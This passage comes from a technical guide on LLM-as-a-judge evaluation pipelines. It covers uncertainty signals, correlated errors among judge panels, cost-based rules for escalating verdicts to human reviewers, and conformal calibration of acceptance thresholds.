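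BPE had a higher AUROC than token probability for all four judges on all three main datasets, but its lead ranged from almost nothing to 0.07. For the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, the lead was never more than 0.009, so the second call mainly helped by making the verdicts about one percentage point more accurate. On a safety dataset, token probability was better than BPE at ranking the smallest judge's errors. On JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning problems, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60.

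The comparison may also be unfair to Simulated Annotators, because Badshah and colleagues counted the five verdicts as votes, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged the probabilities.

BPE needs token probabilities and pairs of answers. A grader that passes or fails single answers, like the one in the running example, has no pair to swap. The developer can still calculate the entropy from the probability of a pass, but this does not correct a bias in the grader.

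### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

A panel of different judges would provide a stronger signal if they erred independently. If nine such judges were each right two-thirds of the time, their unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. But language models have learned from similar data with similar methods, and they often make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main one, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs.

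A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges thus provided about as much information as two independent judges would. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right on about 94% of the items. The actual panel's majority was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

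All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Disagreement still helped to identify errors, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the other 681 items. A developer who escalated all 681 to human reviewers would have caught about 250 of the 280 errors, but the reviewers would have had to check two-thirds of the dataset.

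Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either, as the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies.

Newer and more accurate judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes together carried only as much information as 1.4 independent votes.

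Less accurate judges can add information because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. A panel that measures doubt better may therefore give slightly less accurate verdicts.

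Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. As a panel grows, its number of effective votes approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which *RoPoLL* (2026) reports as 1.4 to 2.0 for its pool of 13 judges, depending on the dataset. Several votes from one model are the least useful, with error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the single-model Qwen3 juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Correlated panels can still help, however. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes but together outperformed every individual judge.

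Better ways of combining votes can recover part of the loss. Ordinary weighted voting gives more accurate judges more weight but assumes their errors are independent, so it counts a shared mistake several times. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. In the fullest version of the model, this tendency can differ between good and bad items, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence of whether an item is good.

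In an extreme case, every judge passes half of the good items and half of the bad ones, but the judges all vote the same way on each good item and independently on bad ones. A single judge's vote then doesn't help tell good items from bad ones, but with enough judges, the degree of agreement identifies the good items almost perfectly.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the model with six judges on three tasks, fitting it to the judges' votes without human labels:

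| Task | Weighted voting, accuracy | Dependence-aware model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

These gains are substantial, but the main comparison is with other ways of combining votes, not with the best single judge. Kohli had less success with other methods. Standard ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. One that adjusted for correlation closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Hossain and colleagues used small sets of human labels to choose between a plain majority and more elaborate rules on eight factuality datasets, and the plain majority won every time. A developer should therefore check any such method against human labels before relying on it.

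### Ignorance and disagreement

All these signals mix two kinds of uncertainty. The judge may be unable to predict what people would say about an item, or people may be divided on it. In Jung and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on items the system declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on items it accepted. Some of the judge's apparent uncertainty therefore reflected disagreement among people.

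When deciding where to spend money on labels, the developer needs to know whether the judge lacks information or the experts themselves disagree. A few more labels can correct the first problem but not the second. An item that divides experts may still need a person, because any single verdict on it is likely to be contested.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. The judge predicts how a group of experts would divide over an item, and a statistical model treats this prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. A regression estimates that number, which represents trust in the judge, from labels the developer already has, using features such as how closely the item resembles others that people have labelled. The model then adds any real labels for the item.

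Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of experts would pass an answer, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as four passes and one fail. If one expert has passed the answer and two have failed it, the totals are five passes and three fails. The best estimate is that 62.5% of experts would pass it, based on evidence equivalent to eight labels. The totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible split of expert opinion.

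The total uncertainty about the next label is the entropy of the best estimate. It splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement + ignorance

Two answers can both have an even split as the best estimate, one with totals of one pass and one fail and the other with totals of 20 and 20. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.693, so a rule based on entropy would treat them alike. By Lail's formulas, ignorance accounts for 0.193 of the total for the first answer and only 0.012 for the second, so another label would teach the developer much more about the first.

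Lail tested the model on 500 simulated three-sided dice, for which the correct answer is known exactly. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from no information to nearly complete. The model was also given up to ten actual rolls, which stood in for human labels. The inherent randomness of each die represented disagreement among experts.

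The two estimates mostly tracked what they were meant to. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge-based prediction's true error and 0.08 with the die's randomness. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. As the model received more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement hardly changed. The test was favourable because Lail included how informative each description was in the regression's inputs.

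The judge's stated confidence was badly misleading. The table shows its average confidence, from 0 to 100, and the average error of its predictions, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

| What the description revealed | Stated confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 0.53 |
| Only that the die was weighted | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Almost everything | 14.8 | 0.007 |

The judge reported far higher confidence when it had no information than when it was almost exactly right. Across all the dice, its errors tended to be larger when its stated confidence was higher, and escalating its least confident predictions worked no better than escalating predictions at random.

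Lail also tried the method on real human disagreement, using 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the collection behind Kohli's datasets. Each pair had 100 human labels, of which the model could see between 0 and 10. Each rule chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and Lail measured how much closer the estimates came to the true division of opinion:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
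|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing pairs by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which was no better than choosing at random. But a rule that picked the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The regression had assigned nearly the same trust to every pair, equivalent to about five labels, so the ignorance estimate depended mostly on how many real labels a pair already had.

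The 15.0 also comes from an exploratory comparison, so it is weaker evidence for the ignorance ranking than a planned test would have been. Lail had planned to test a related score, the expected benefit of one more label, but its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

The fewest-labels rule works only if some items have more labels than others. In the running example, none of the 10,000 answers has a label at first, so the rule gives no way to choose between them. It becomes useful later, when the developer has a partly labelled calibration set and wants to know which items to buy more labels for.

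### Choosing a signal and testing it

The best signal depends on what the judge does and what the developer can read from it. This table gives a reasonable first choice for each case:

| Situation | Signal to try first |
|---|---|
| The judge compares two answers, and token probabilities are available | BPE |
| The judge passes or fails single answers, and token probabilities are available | The entropy of the probability of a pass, read before the judge writes any reasoning |
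| No token probabilities, and the judge checks claims against a source | A score based on the written reasoning, fitted on human labels |
| No token probabilities, and other kinds of task | Stated confidence with a warning against overconfidence, plus a swap of the order if there are two answers |
| Several judges are already in use | Disagreement among them, without treating unanimity as proof |
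| The developer wants to buy more labels for a partly labelled set | The number of existing labels, fewest first |

Once there are human labels, a developer can test a signal in an afternoon. In the running example, the calibration set of 500 answers would contain about 50 wrong verdicts. The developer sorts the answers by uncertainty and counts the wrong verdicts among the 100 most uncertain. If the signal were useless, about 10 would be wrong, and the chance of finding 16 or more would be below one in thirty. A count that high is therefore good evidence that the signal tends to rank wrong verdicts as more uncertain. With an AUROC of 0.78, the count would be about 27.

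The developer should repeat the count for passed answers alone, because a signal may catch false rejects but miss the false accepts that end up in the training data. Only about 15 of the 330 passes among the 500 answers would be false accepts. A useless signal would put three of them in the most uncertain fifth, and a weak one might put four or five there, a difference too small to detect. Labelling a few hundred more passed answers would give a clearer result.

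Doing well on this test does not by itself guarantee a particular error rate. That guarantee requires calibrating the threshold on human labels. The test result also applies only to the judge, prompt and output format that the developer used, so the developer needs to repeat the test after changing any of them.

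## Setting the threshold from the costs of error, review and delay

An uncertainty score ranks the verdicts, but the developer still has to decide how many of the most uncertain ones people should review. That depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does, how much a review costs, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system can either classify an item or reject it, which leaves it undecided. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs e, and a rejection costs r. If an answer has a chance p of being wrong, acting on it costs p × e on average. The system should therefore reject the item when p × e is greater than r, or:

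p > r / e

In an evaluation pipeline, rejecting an item means escalating it, and r is the cost of the review, including any cost of delay. If a review costs 4 and acting on a wrong verdict costs 200, the threshold is 4 / 200 = 0.02. Only the ratio matters, so both costs can be measured in dollars or in minutes of work. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty is worth reviewing if the review costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but not if it costs 40%.

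An ordinary program should make this comparison, because language models do it unreliably. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to either make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, or escalate them. They told each model how often a simple predictor was right in similar cases. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the predictor was right about 53% of the time, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until that figure reached about 91%. The researchers then told some models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the correct cut-off. With this information, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 63.9% of cases, and in 78.8% when it could also reason at length.

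The developer should also keep the costs out of the judge's prompt. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared the probabilities that four LLM code reviewers gave under different stated costs. All four gave probabilities that led to higher losses when the prompt stated an error cost of 10 than when it stated equal costs.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule doesn't account for what happens to an item after the system rejects it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that includes the expert who receives the item. Under this version, the system should defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking the expert.

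Suppose the reviewer is wrong on a share h of the escalated items, and each of these mistakes also costs e. A review then costs r + h × e on average, so escalating is cheaper when p × e is greater than r + h × e. Dividing by e gives the threshold:

p > r / e + h

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. With r = 4 and h = 0.05, the thresholds are:

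| Cost of acting on a wrong verdict | r / e | h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

Making errors twenty times as costly lowers the threshold by less than 0.02, and no increase in their cost can lower it below h. When p is under 0.05, the grader is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer, so sending those items to the reviewer adds errors.

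Beyond that point the developer needs better review, because more of the same review won't help. For an item with p = 0.10 and an error cost of 4,000, acting on the verdict costs 400 on average, while a review costs 4 + 200 = 204, nearly all of it from the reviewer's own mistakes. A more careful review that cost 8 instead of 4 but was wrong only 1% of the time would reduce the total to 48. It would also lower the threshold to 0.012, giving the developer good reason to escalate more items.

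Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested how accurate a reviewer has to be for review to help. Their model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon, and a rule picks the days that an expert should check. Review improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the model on those days, which here meant more than 93.05% of the time. Without review, the decisions were 92.7% accurate. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered this to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

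The formula uses one value of h for every item. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies models that pass hard items to a second model, which plays the same role as the reviewer here. It shows that a single confidence threshold is optimal if the second model's error rate is the same for every item. The threshold can fail if the second model is a specialist or if the correct labels are themselves unreliable. For example, sending an item with p = 0.30 to reviewers makes an error more likely if they get 35% of such items wrong. This is a real possibility, since Jung and colleagues found that people agreed less often on the items their judge declined. h can also change as reviewers learn or tire, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule then has to use the reviewer's current reliability.

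### When a false accept costs more than a false reject

So far, every wrong verdict has had the same cost. In the running example, a false accept puts a bad answer into the training data, while a false reject only loses a good answer that the model can replace. Suppose a false accept costs 100, a false reject 2 and a review 1, and the reviewer is always right. Let q be the chance that the answer is bad. The three options then have these expected costs:

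- pass the answer: 100 × q
- fail the answer: 2 × (1 − q)
- ask a person: 1

Review has a lower expected cost than passing when q is above 1/100, and than failing when q is below 1 − 1/2. It is therefore the best of the three options when q is between 0.01 and 0.5.

| Chance that the answer is bad | Pass | Fail | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.90 | 1 | Review |
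| 0.30 | 30 | 1.40 | 1 | Review |
| 0.70 | 70 | 0.60 | 1 | Fail |

A single threshold on the chance of a wrong verdict would not account for this difference. At a 30% chance of being wrong, a pass needs a review but a fail does not. If a false reject cost no more than a review, the developer could discard every doubtful answer instead of reviewing it.

The band can guide the developer even if the grader gives only verdicts. Of the 10,000 answers, the grader passed 6,600, of which 4.5% were bad, and failed 3,400, of which 79% were bad. On average, the passes fall inside the review band and the fails outside it. The total costs are:

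| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Act on every verdict | 31,400 |
| Discard all 10,000 answers | 14,000 |
| Review all 10,000 answers | 10,000 |
| Review the 6,600 passes and discard the fails | 8,000 |

With a good uncertainty score, the developer could cut the cost further by skipping the passes whose chance of being bad is below 1%.

Reviewer error sharply narrows the range of q in which review is worthwhile. If the reviewer misjudges 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, that range is about 0.012 to 0.13. Above 0.13, the bad answers the reviewer misses do more harm than discarding good ones would.

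Yu and colleagues used similar costs for their river, with 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, an expert should check a "safe" prediction if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction if it exceeds 33.3%. Acting on the model's unadjusted predictions cost about 2.6 per day. Moving the cut-off to account for the unequal costs, without any reviewer, reduced this to 0.596. Chow's rule, with a perfect reviewer checking 31% of days, reduced it to 0.416. Most of the saving therefore came from moving the cut-off, which a developer can do before hiring reviewers.

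Developers can also make the grader stricter by requiring several judges to agree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels of up to six models on 492 database queries written by AI, and accepted a query only if every judge approved it. Ullah and Serwadda chose this rule because a wrongly accepted query can silently corrupt later work, while a rejected query goes to a person. Some judges working alone accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer, but they also rejected more of the correct queries.

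### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Postponing an irreversible step can be better than taking it now, even when the step looks worthwhile on average. Economists developed this argument for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to development that permanently destroys a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) discussed a ring road through the forests around Paris and showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible options too often. Using averages leaves out quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

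Suppose a developer is about to release a model's weights. A sound model is worth 100 to the developer. There is a 3% chance of a hidden fault, which would cause a permanent loss of 1,000. Waiting a month costs 10 and will reveal whether the fault exists, in which case the developer cancels the release. The expected values are:

release now: 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 67

wait a month: 0.97 × 100 − 10 = 87

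The release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test today, because 67 is more than zero. Waiting is still better by 20, since it avoids an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 10.

If the developer hosts the model instead, and can undo all the harm from a fault for 50, the expected cost of launching now is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. Waiting costs 10, so the developer should launch. Waiting is the better choice when the chance of a fault exceeds 10 / 1,000 = 1% for the permanent step, or 10 / 50 = 20% for the reversible one.

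The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 argument assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. A developer may learn nothing from leaving a model on a server for a month. The delayed release would then be worth 57, 10 less than releasing now.

If the developer spends the month testing, the tests must have more than a one-in-three chance of finding the fault to justify the delay. If they have a one-in-two chance but would also wrongly block 10% of sound models, waiting is worth 62.3, and the developer should release now. A delay is therefore justified only when a specific test could change the decision. For faults that appear only in use, the developer may learn more from a small hosted launch than from waiting, and can still withdraw the model.

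The argument is simplest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a set of weights. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail under certain preferences about how benefits are spread over time.

### When the costs are guesses

The most common objection to cost-based thresholds is that nobody knows the costs, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues. The cost of review is usually easy to estimate. For a content-moderation system, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) multiplied the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error was harder to estimate and relied on a projection of how much business the company would lose when customers left. The cost of one bad training example is even harder to estimate.

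A rough estimate of the cost of an error is often good enough, and the developer can check this by calculating the threshold for a range of costs. With r = 4 and h = 0.05, raising the cost from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold only from 0.054 to 0.050. Raising it from 50 to 500 lowers the threshold from 0.13 to 0.058, so a better estimate is worth some effort in that range. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 reviews. At 5, their review policy cost slightly more than full automation, and at 10 it cost 19.2% less. The share of days sent to a person levelled off at 44%. For that decision, the difference between 5 and 10 mattered far more than the difference between 100 and 500.

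The developer can also limit errors or reviews instead of assigning them costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes deciding as many items as possible automatically while keeping the error rate among them below a target. Another approach is to cap the share of items that go to review, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends when reviewers' capacity is the bottleneck.

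However, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, each cap on the share of deferred items corresponds to some cost of deferring. Suppose reviewers have time for 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and the least doubtful answer they reach has p = 0.12. With r = 4 and h = 0.05, the developer is acting as if a wrong verdict cost 4 / (0.12 − 0.05), or about 57. If the developer believes a wrong verdict actually costs 4,000, they have too few reviewers.

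When review capacity is limited, the most doubtful items are not always the best to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the impact of a mistake, the cost of the review and whether the reviewer can do anything about the problem.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The formulas also require p to be calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with consistent bias in p in either direction. If a grader's p is always 0.05 too low and the threshold is 0.07, the pipeline acts on verdicts whose true chance of being wrong is as high as 0.12. When errors cost 200, acting on such a verdict costs 24 on average, while reviewing it would cost 14.

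Such biases are common. The models in their experiments overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. An accurate average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some moderation decisions. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each type of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

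*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold an item falls, so the probabilities do not have to be accurate everywhere. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

This helps less when the threshold is very low, because there are few errors near it to learn from. Yu and colleagues had 1,195 days of data, with about 98 errors, to train an estimator that had to recognise a 1% risk. The estimator ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and its total cost per day was higher, at 0.567 against 0.416.

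Probabilities are least reliable on unfamiliar data. When Yu and colleagues applied the model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A check for unusual inputs flagged every one of those days, so the system sent them all to a person. Assuming the reviewer made no mistakes, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. An evaluation pipeline can also send decisions to a person when it receives a new type of task, until the developer has labels to recalibrate the grader.

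### When rare disasters dominate the sum

Suppose one verdict in 10,000 contains an error that would cost 10 million. This adds 1,000 to the expected cost of acting on each verdict. Ordinary errors, at a 10% error rate and a cost of 200 each, add only 20. Even a reviewer who caught only half of the rare errors would save 500 per item, so under the formula every item would go to a person. That conclusion would depend almost entirely on the rate and cost of the rare errors, which the developer has no good way to measure.

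Low error rates are hard to establish by testing. Lonkar calculates that a developer who wants 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in 1,000 items must check about 2,995 independent items and find no errors. For a rate below one in 10,000, the same formula gives about 30,000 items.

Lonkar proposes a fixed limit for each critical kind of error, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. In a financial document, these errors include a wrong amount and a missing minus sign. In training data, they might include private information and instructions for causing harm. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the system must not act without a person, and the developer must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

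For steps that are both grave and hard to undo, the developer can skip the calculation and always require a person's approval, as Ghanem's rule does. If such a step is too urgent to wait for approval, Ghanem would not let the machine take it.

Under an always-review rule, the reviewer can still make mistakes. If the reviewer misses 5% of the disasters in this example, the remaining expected loss is 50 per item, more than twice the loss from all the ordinary errors. The developer can reduce this loss by adding a second, independent check or by making the step reversible.

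## Calibrating the threshold on human labels

The cost formulas above need an accurate probability that each verdict is wrong, which raw uncertainty scores rarely provide. If the developer calibrates the threshold on human labels instead, the scores only have to rank the verdicts well. The developer chooses a target for the accepted-set error rate, the share of wrong verdicts among those the pipeline acts on without a person, and then uses the labels to find the highest uncertainty threshold that meets the target.

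The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the target error rate before seeing any labels.
2. Draw a calibration set at random from the outputs that the pipeline will grade, and have people label every item.
3. Run the grader on the same items, with the prompt it will use later, and record each verdict and its uncertainty score.
4. Sort the items by uncertainty and try a series of thresholds. At each one, count the verdicts it would accept and how many of them contradict the human label.
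5. Keep the loosest threshold that passes a statistical test.
6. Act on new verdicts that fall within the threshold, and escalate the rest.

This works only if the new items and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

### Why matching the target is not enough

The simplest test for step 5 is whether the accepted verdicts in the calibration set meet the target. Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as the judge, using 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. The chosen threshold met the target on the test set in only 47.5% of splits for summaries and 54.4% for chatbot answers. A developer who picks the loosest threshold that passes this test will often pick one that met the target on the calibration set by chance.

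Trusting the judge's own confidence was worse. Accepting every verdict the judge gave with at least 85% confidence brought agreement with people to 85% in only 0.1% of splits. A useful test therefore needs a safety margin, and researchers have proposed two kinds.

### A bound that holds with high probability

Jung and colleagues set the margin so that a bad threshold is unlikely to pass. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration items and its true error rate is exactly 5%. The number of errors in the sample then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 15. The chance of nine or fewer errors is about 7%, and the chance of ten or fewer is about 11%. A developer who tolerates a 10% risk of approving a bad threshold can therefore allow up to nine errors.

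In general, a threshold that accepts n items with k errors passes if

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

where α is the target error rate, δ is the tolerated risk, and Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n items when each has a chance α of being wrong. With a 5% target and δ = 10%, at least 45 accepted items are needed even if none is wrong. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59, and 300 accepted items may include only eight errors.

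This test covers one threshold, but the developer tries many, and each extra test raises the chance that a bad threshold passes. Jung and colleagues solve this with fixed-sequence testing. They start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The developer can therefore try hundreds of thresholds without making each test stricter.

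A threshold that accepts too few items fails automatically and ends the scan, so the developer has to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough items, without looking at the labels. For example, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration items.

### A bound that holds on average

SCOPE, the method that Badshah and colleagues built around their two-order uncertainty score, aims to keep the error rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. A threshold passes if

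errors − target × accepted items ≤ −1

At a 5% target, 300 accepted items can include at most 14 errors. Each correct verdict adds 0.05 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.95. The total must be at least 1 to cover the worst effect one new item could have. With 286 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones, it is 14.3 − 13.3 = 1. Fewer than 20 accepted items can never pass, because their total is below 1 even without errors.

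SCOPE keeps the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one fails. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 240 items with 12 errors, one more than the rule allows, while a looser one accepts 300 items with 14 errors, which the rule allows. SCOPE keeps the looser threshold.

Later work casts doubt on the claim by Badshah and colleagues that this is guaranteed for calibration sets of any size. Their proof treats the new item and the calibration items as interchangeable even after the developer has chosen the threshold. But the developer chose that threshold because it did well on the calibration items, so a new item may do worse. The usual proof for such methods also requires that tightening the threshold never raise the loss. Here, tightening can raise the loss by removing a correct verdict.

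Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that an average guarantee for this kind of selection needs an extra term:

error rate ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

n is the size of the whole calibration set. K measures how far the threshold can move along the sorted list when one item is removed, averaged over possible datasets. If K is 2, a 5% target with 500 labels gives a bound of about 5.8%.

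The correction is often small. In an image-classification test with 1,000 labels, Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Without the correction, accuracy was just under the 90% target. A developer can make the same estimate and subtract it from the target before calibrating.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, finds that the possible excess shrinks as the calibration set grows and rises only logarithmically with the number of thresholds tried. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) use a rule very close to SCOPE's but claim only that it holds as the calibration set becomes very large. They also require every stricter threshold on the list to pass, which excludes thresholds that pass by luck when a stricter one fails.

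### The two rules on the same data

The table applies both rules to the running example, with a calibration set of 500 answers, a 5% target and, as before, an assumed AUROC of 0.78 for the uncertainty score. It shows how many wrong verdicts the developer would expect at each threshold.

| Answers accepted | Wrong verdicts expected | Errors allowed by SCOPE | Errors allowed by Jung and colleagues (δ = 10%) |
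|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 300 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 350 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| 500 | 50 | 24 | 18 |

If the sample matches these expectations, SCOPE accepts 350 of the 500 answers (70% coverage). The high-probability rule accepts 200 (40%) if the scan starts at 200. If the scan starts at 100, the first test fails and the pipeline must escalate every answer. With so few errors to count, one more or one fewer can change the result.

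The stricter rule would accept more answers if it had more labels. With 2,000 labels, it would accept about 63% of the answers. People would then label 2,000 answers and review about 3,000 of the remaining 8,000, or 5,000 in total. With 500 labels, they would label 500 and review 5,700, or 6,200 in total. Labeling the extra 1,500 answers would therefore reduce the total number people have to check by about 1,200.

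The high-probability rule suits an irreversible step better. A developer who releases a dataset calibrates once and acts once, so the better thresholds that other calibration sets would have given cannot make up for a bad one. A threshold that accepts 300 calibration items and has a true error rate of 6% would pass SCOPE's test about one time in five, and the stricter test about one time in a hundred. The developer can also lower δ to 5% or 1% and pay for more labels.

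The average rule is reasonable when the developer recalibrates often and can correct mistakes, as with scores on an internal dashboard, because bad thresholds and good ones then balance out over time. Under either rule, an irreversible step needs a person's approval.

### Coverage and error in the experiments

Jung and colleagues tested their rule with a series of three judges, from the cheap Mistral-7B to GPT-4. They used about 400 to 500 calibration labels and a δ of 10%, so at least 90% of the splits should meet the target.

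| Dataset | Target error rate | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 15% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a test set for judges) | 20% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

On ChatArena, the average error rate was 14.2%, a little below the 15% target. To meet the guarantee, the automated evaluator abstains on the remaining 37% of the pairs, which people must judge or leave unjudged.

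Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs of answers per dataset, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 splits. The target error rate was 10%. The ranges below cover four judges on the first three datasets and two on the others.

| Dataset | Coverage | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% to 54.3% | 9.7% to 9.9% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% to 98.3% | 9.8% to 9.9% |
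| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% to 58.3% | 9.7% to 9.9% |
| JudgeBench | 2.3% to 11.4% | 5.2% to 5.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.9% to 20.0% | 9.4% to 9.5% |

SCOPE's average error rate met the target in every case, so the theoretical gap caused no visible problem here. But error rates varied between splits. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safe and harmful answers, the smaller judge's error rate averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, so many splits probably exceeded the 10% target. Part of this variation comes from the small number of accepted test items.

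A strict error target can leave the judge very little to decide. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the target from 10% to 5% on MT-Bench, coverage (the share of cases the judge decides) fell from 54.3% to 7.2% for the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and to 1.8% for the smallest. A developer who needs a 5% error rate on such data would do better to improve the judge than to adjust the threshold.

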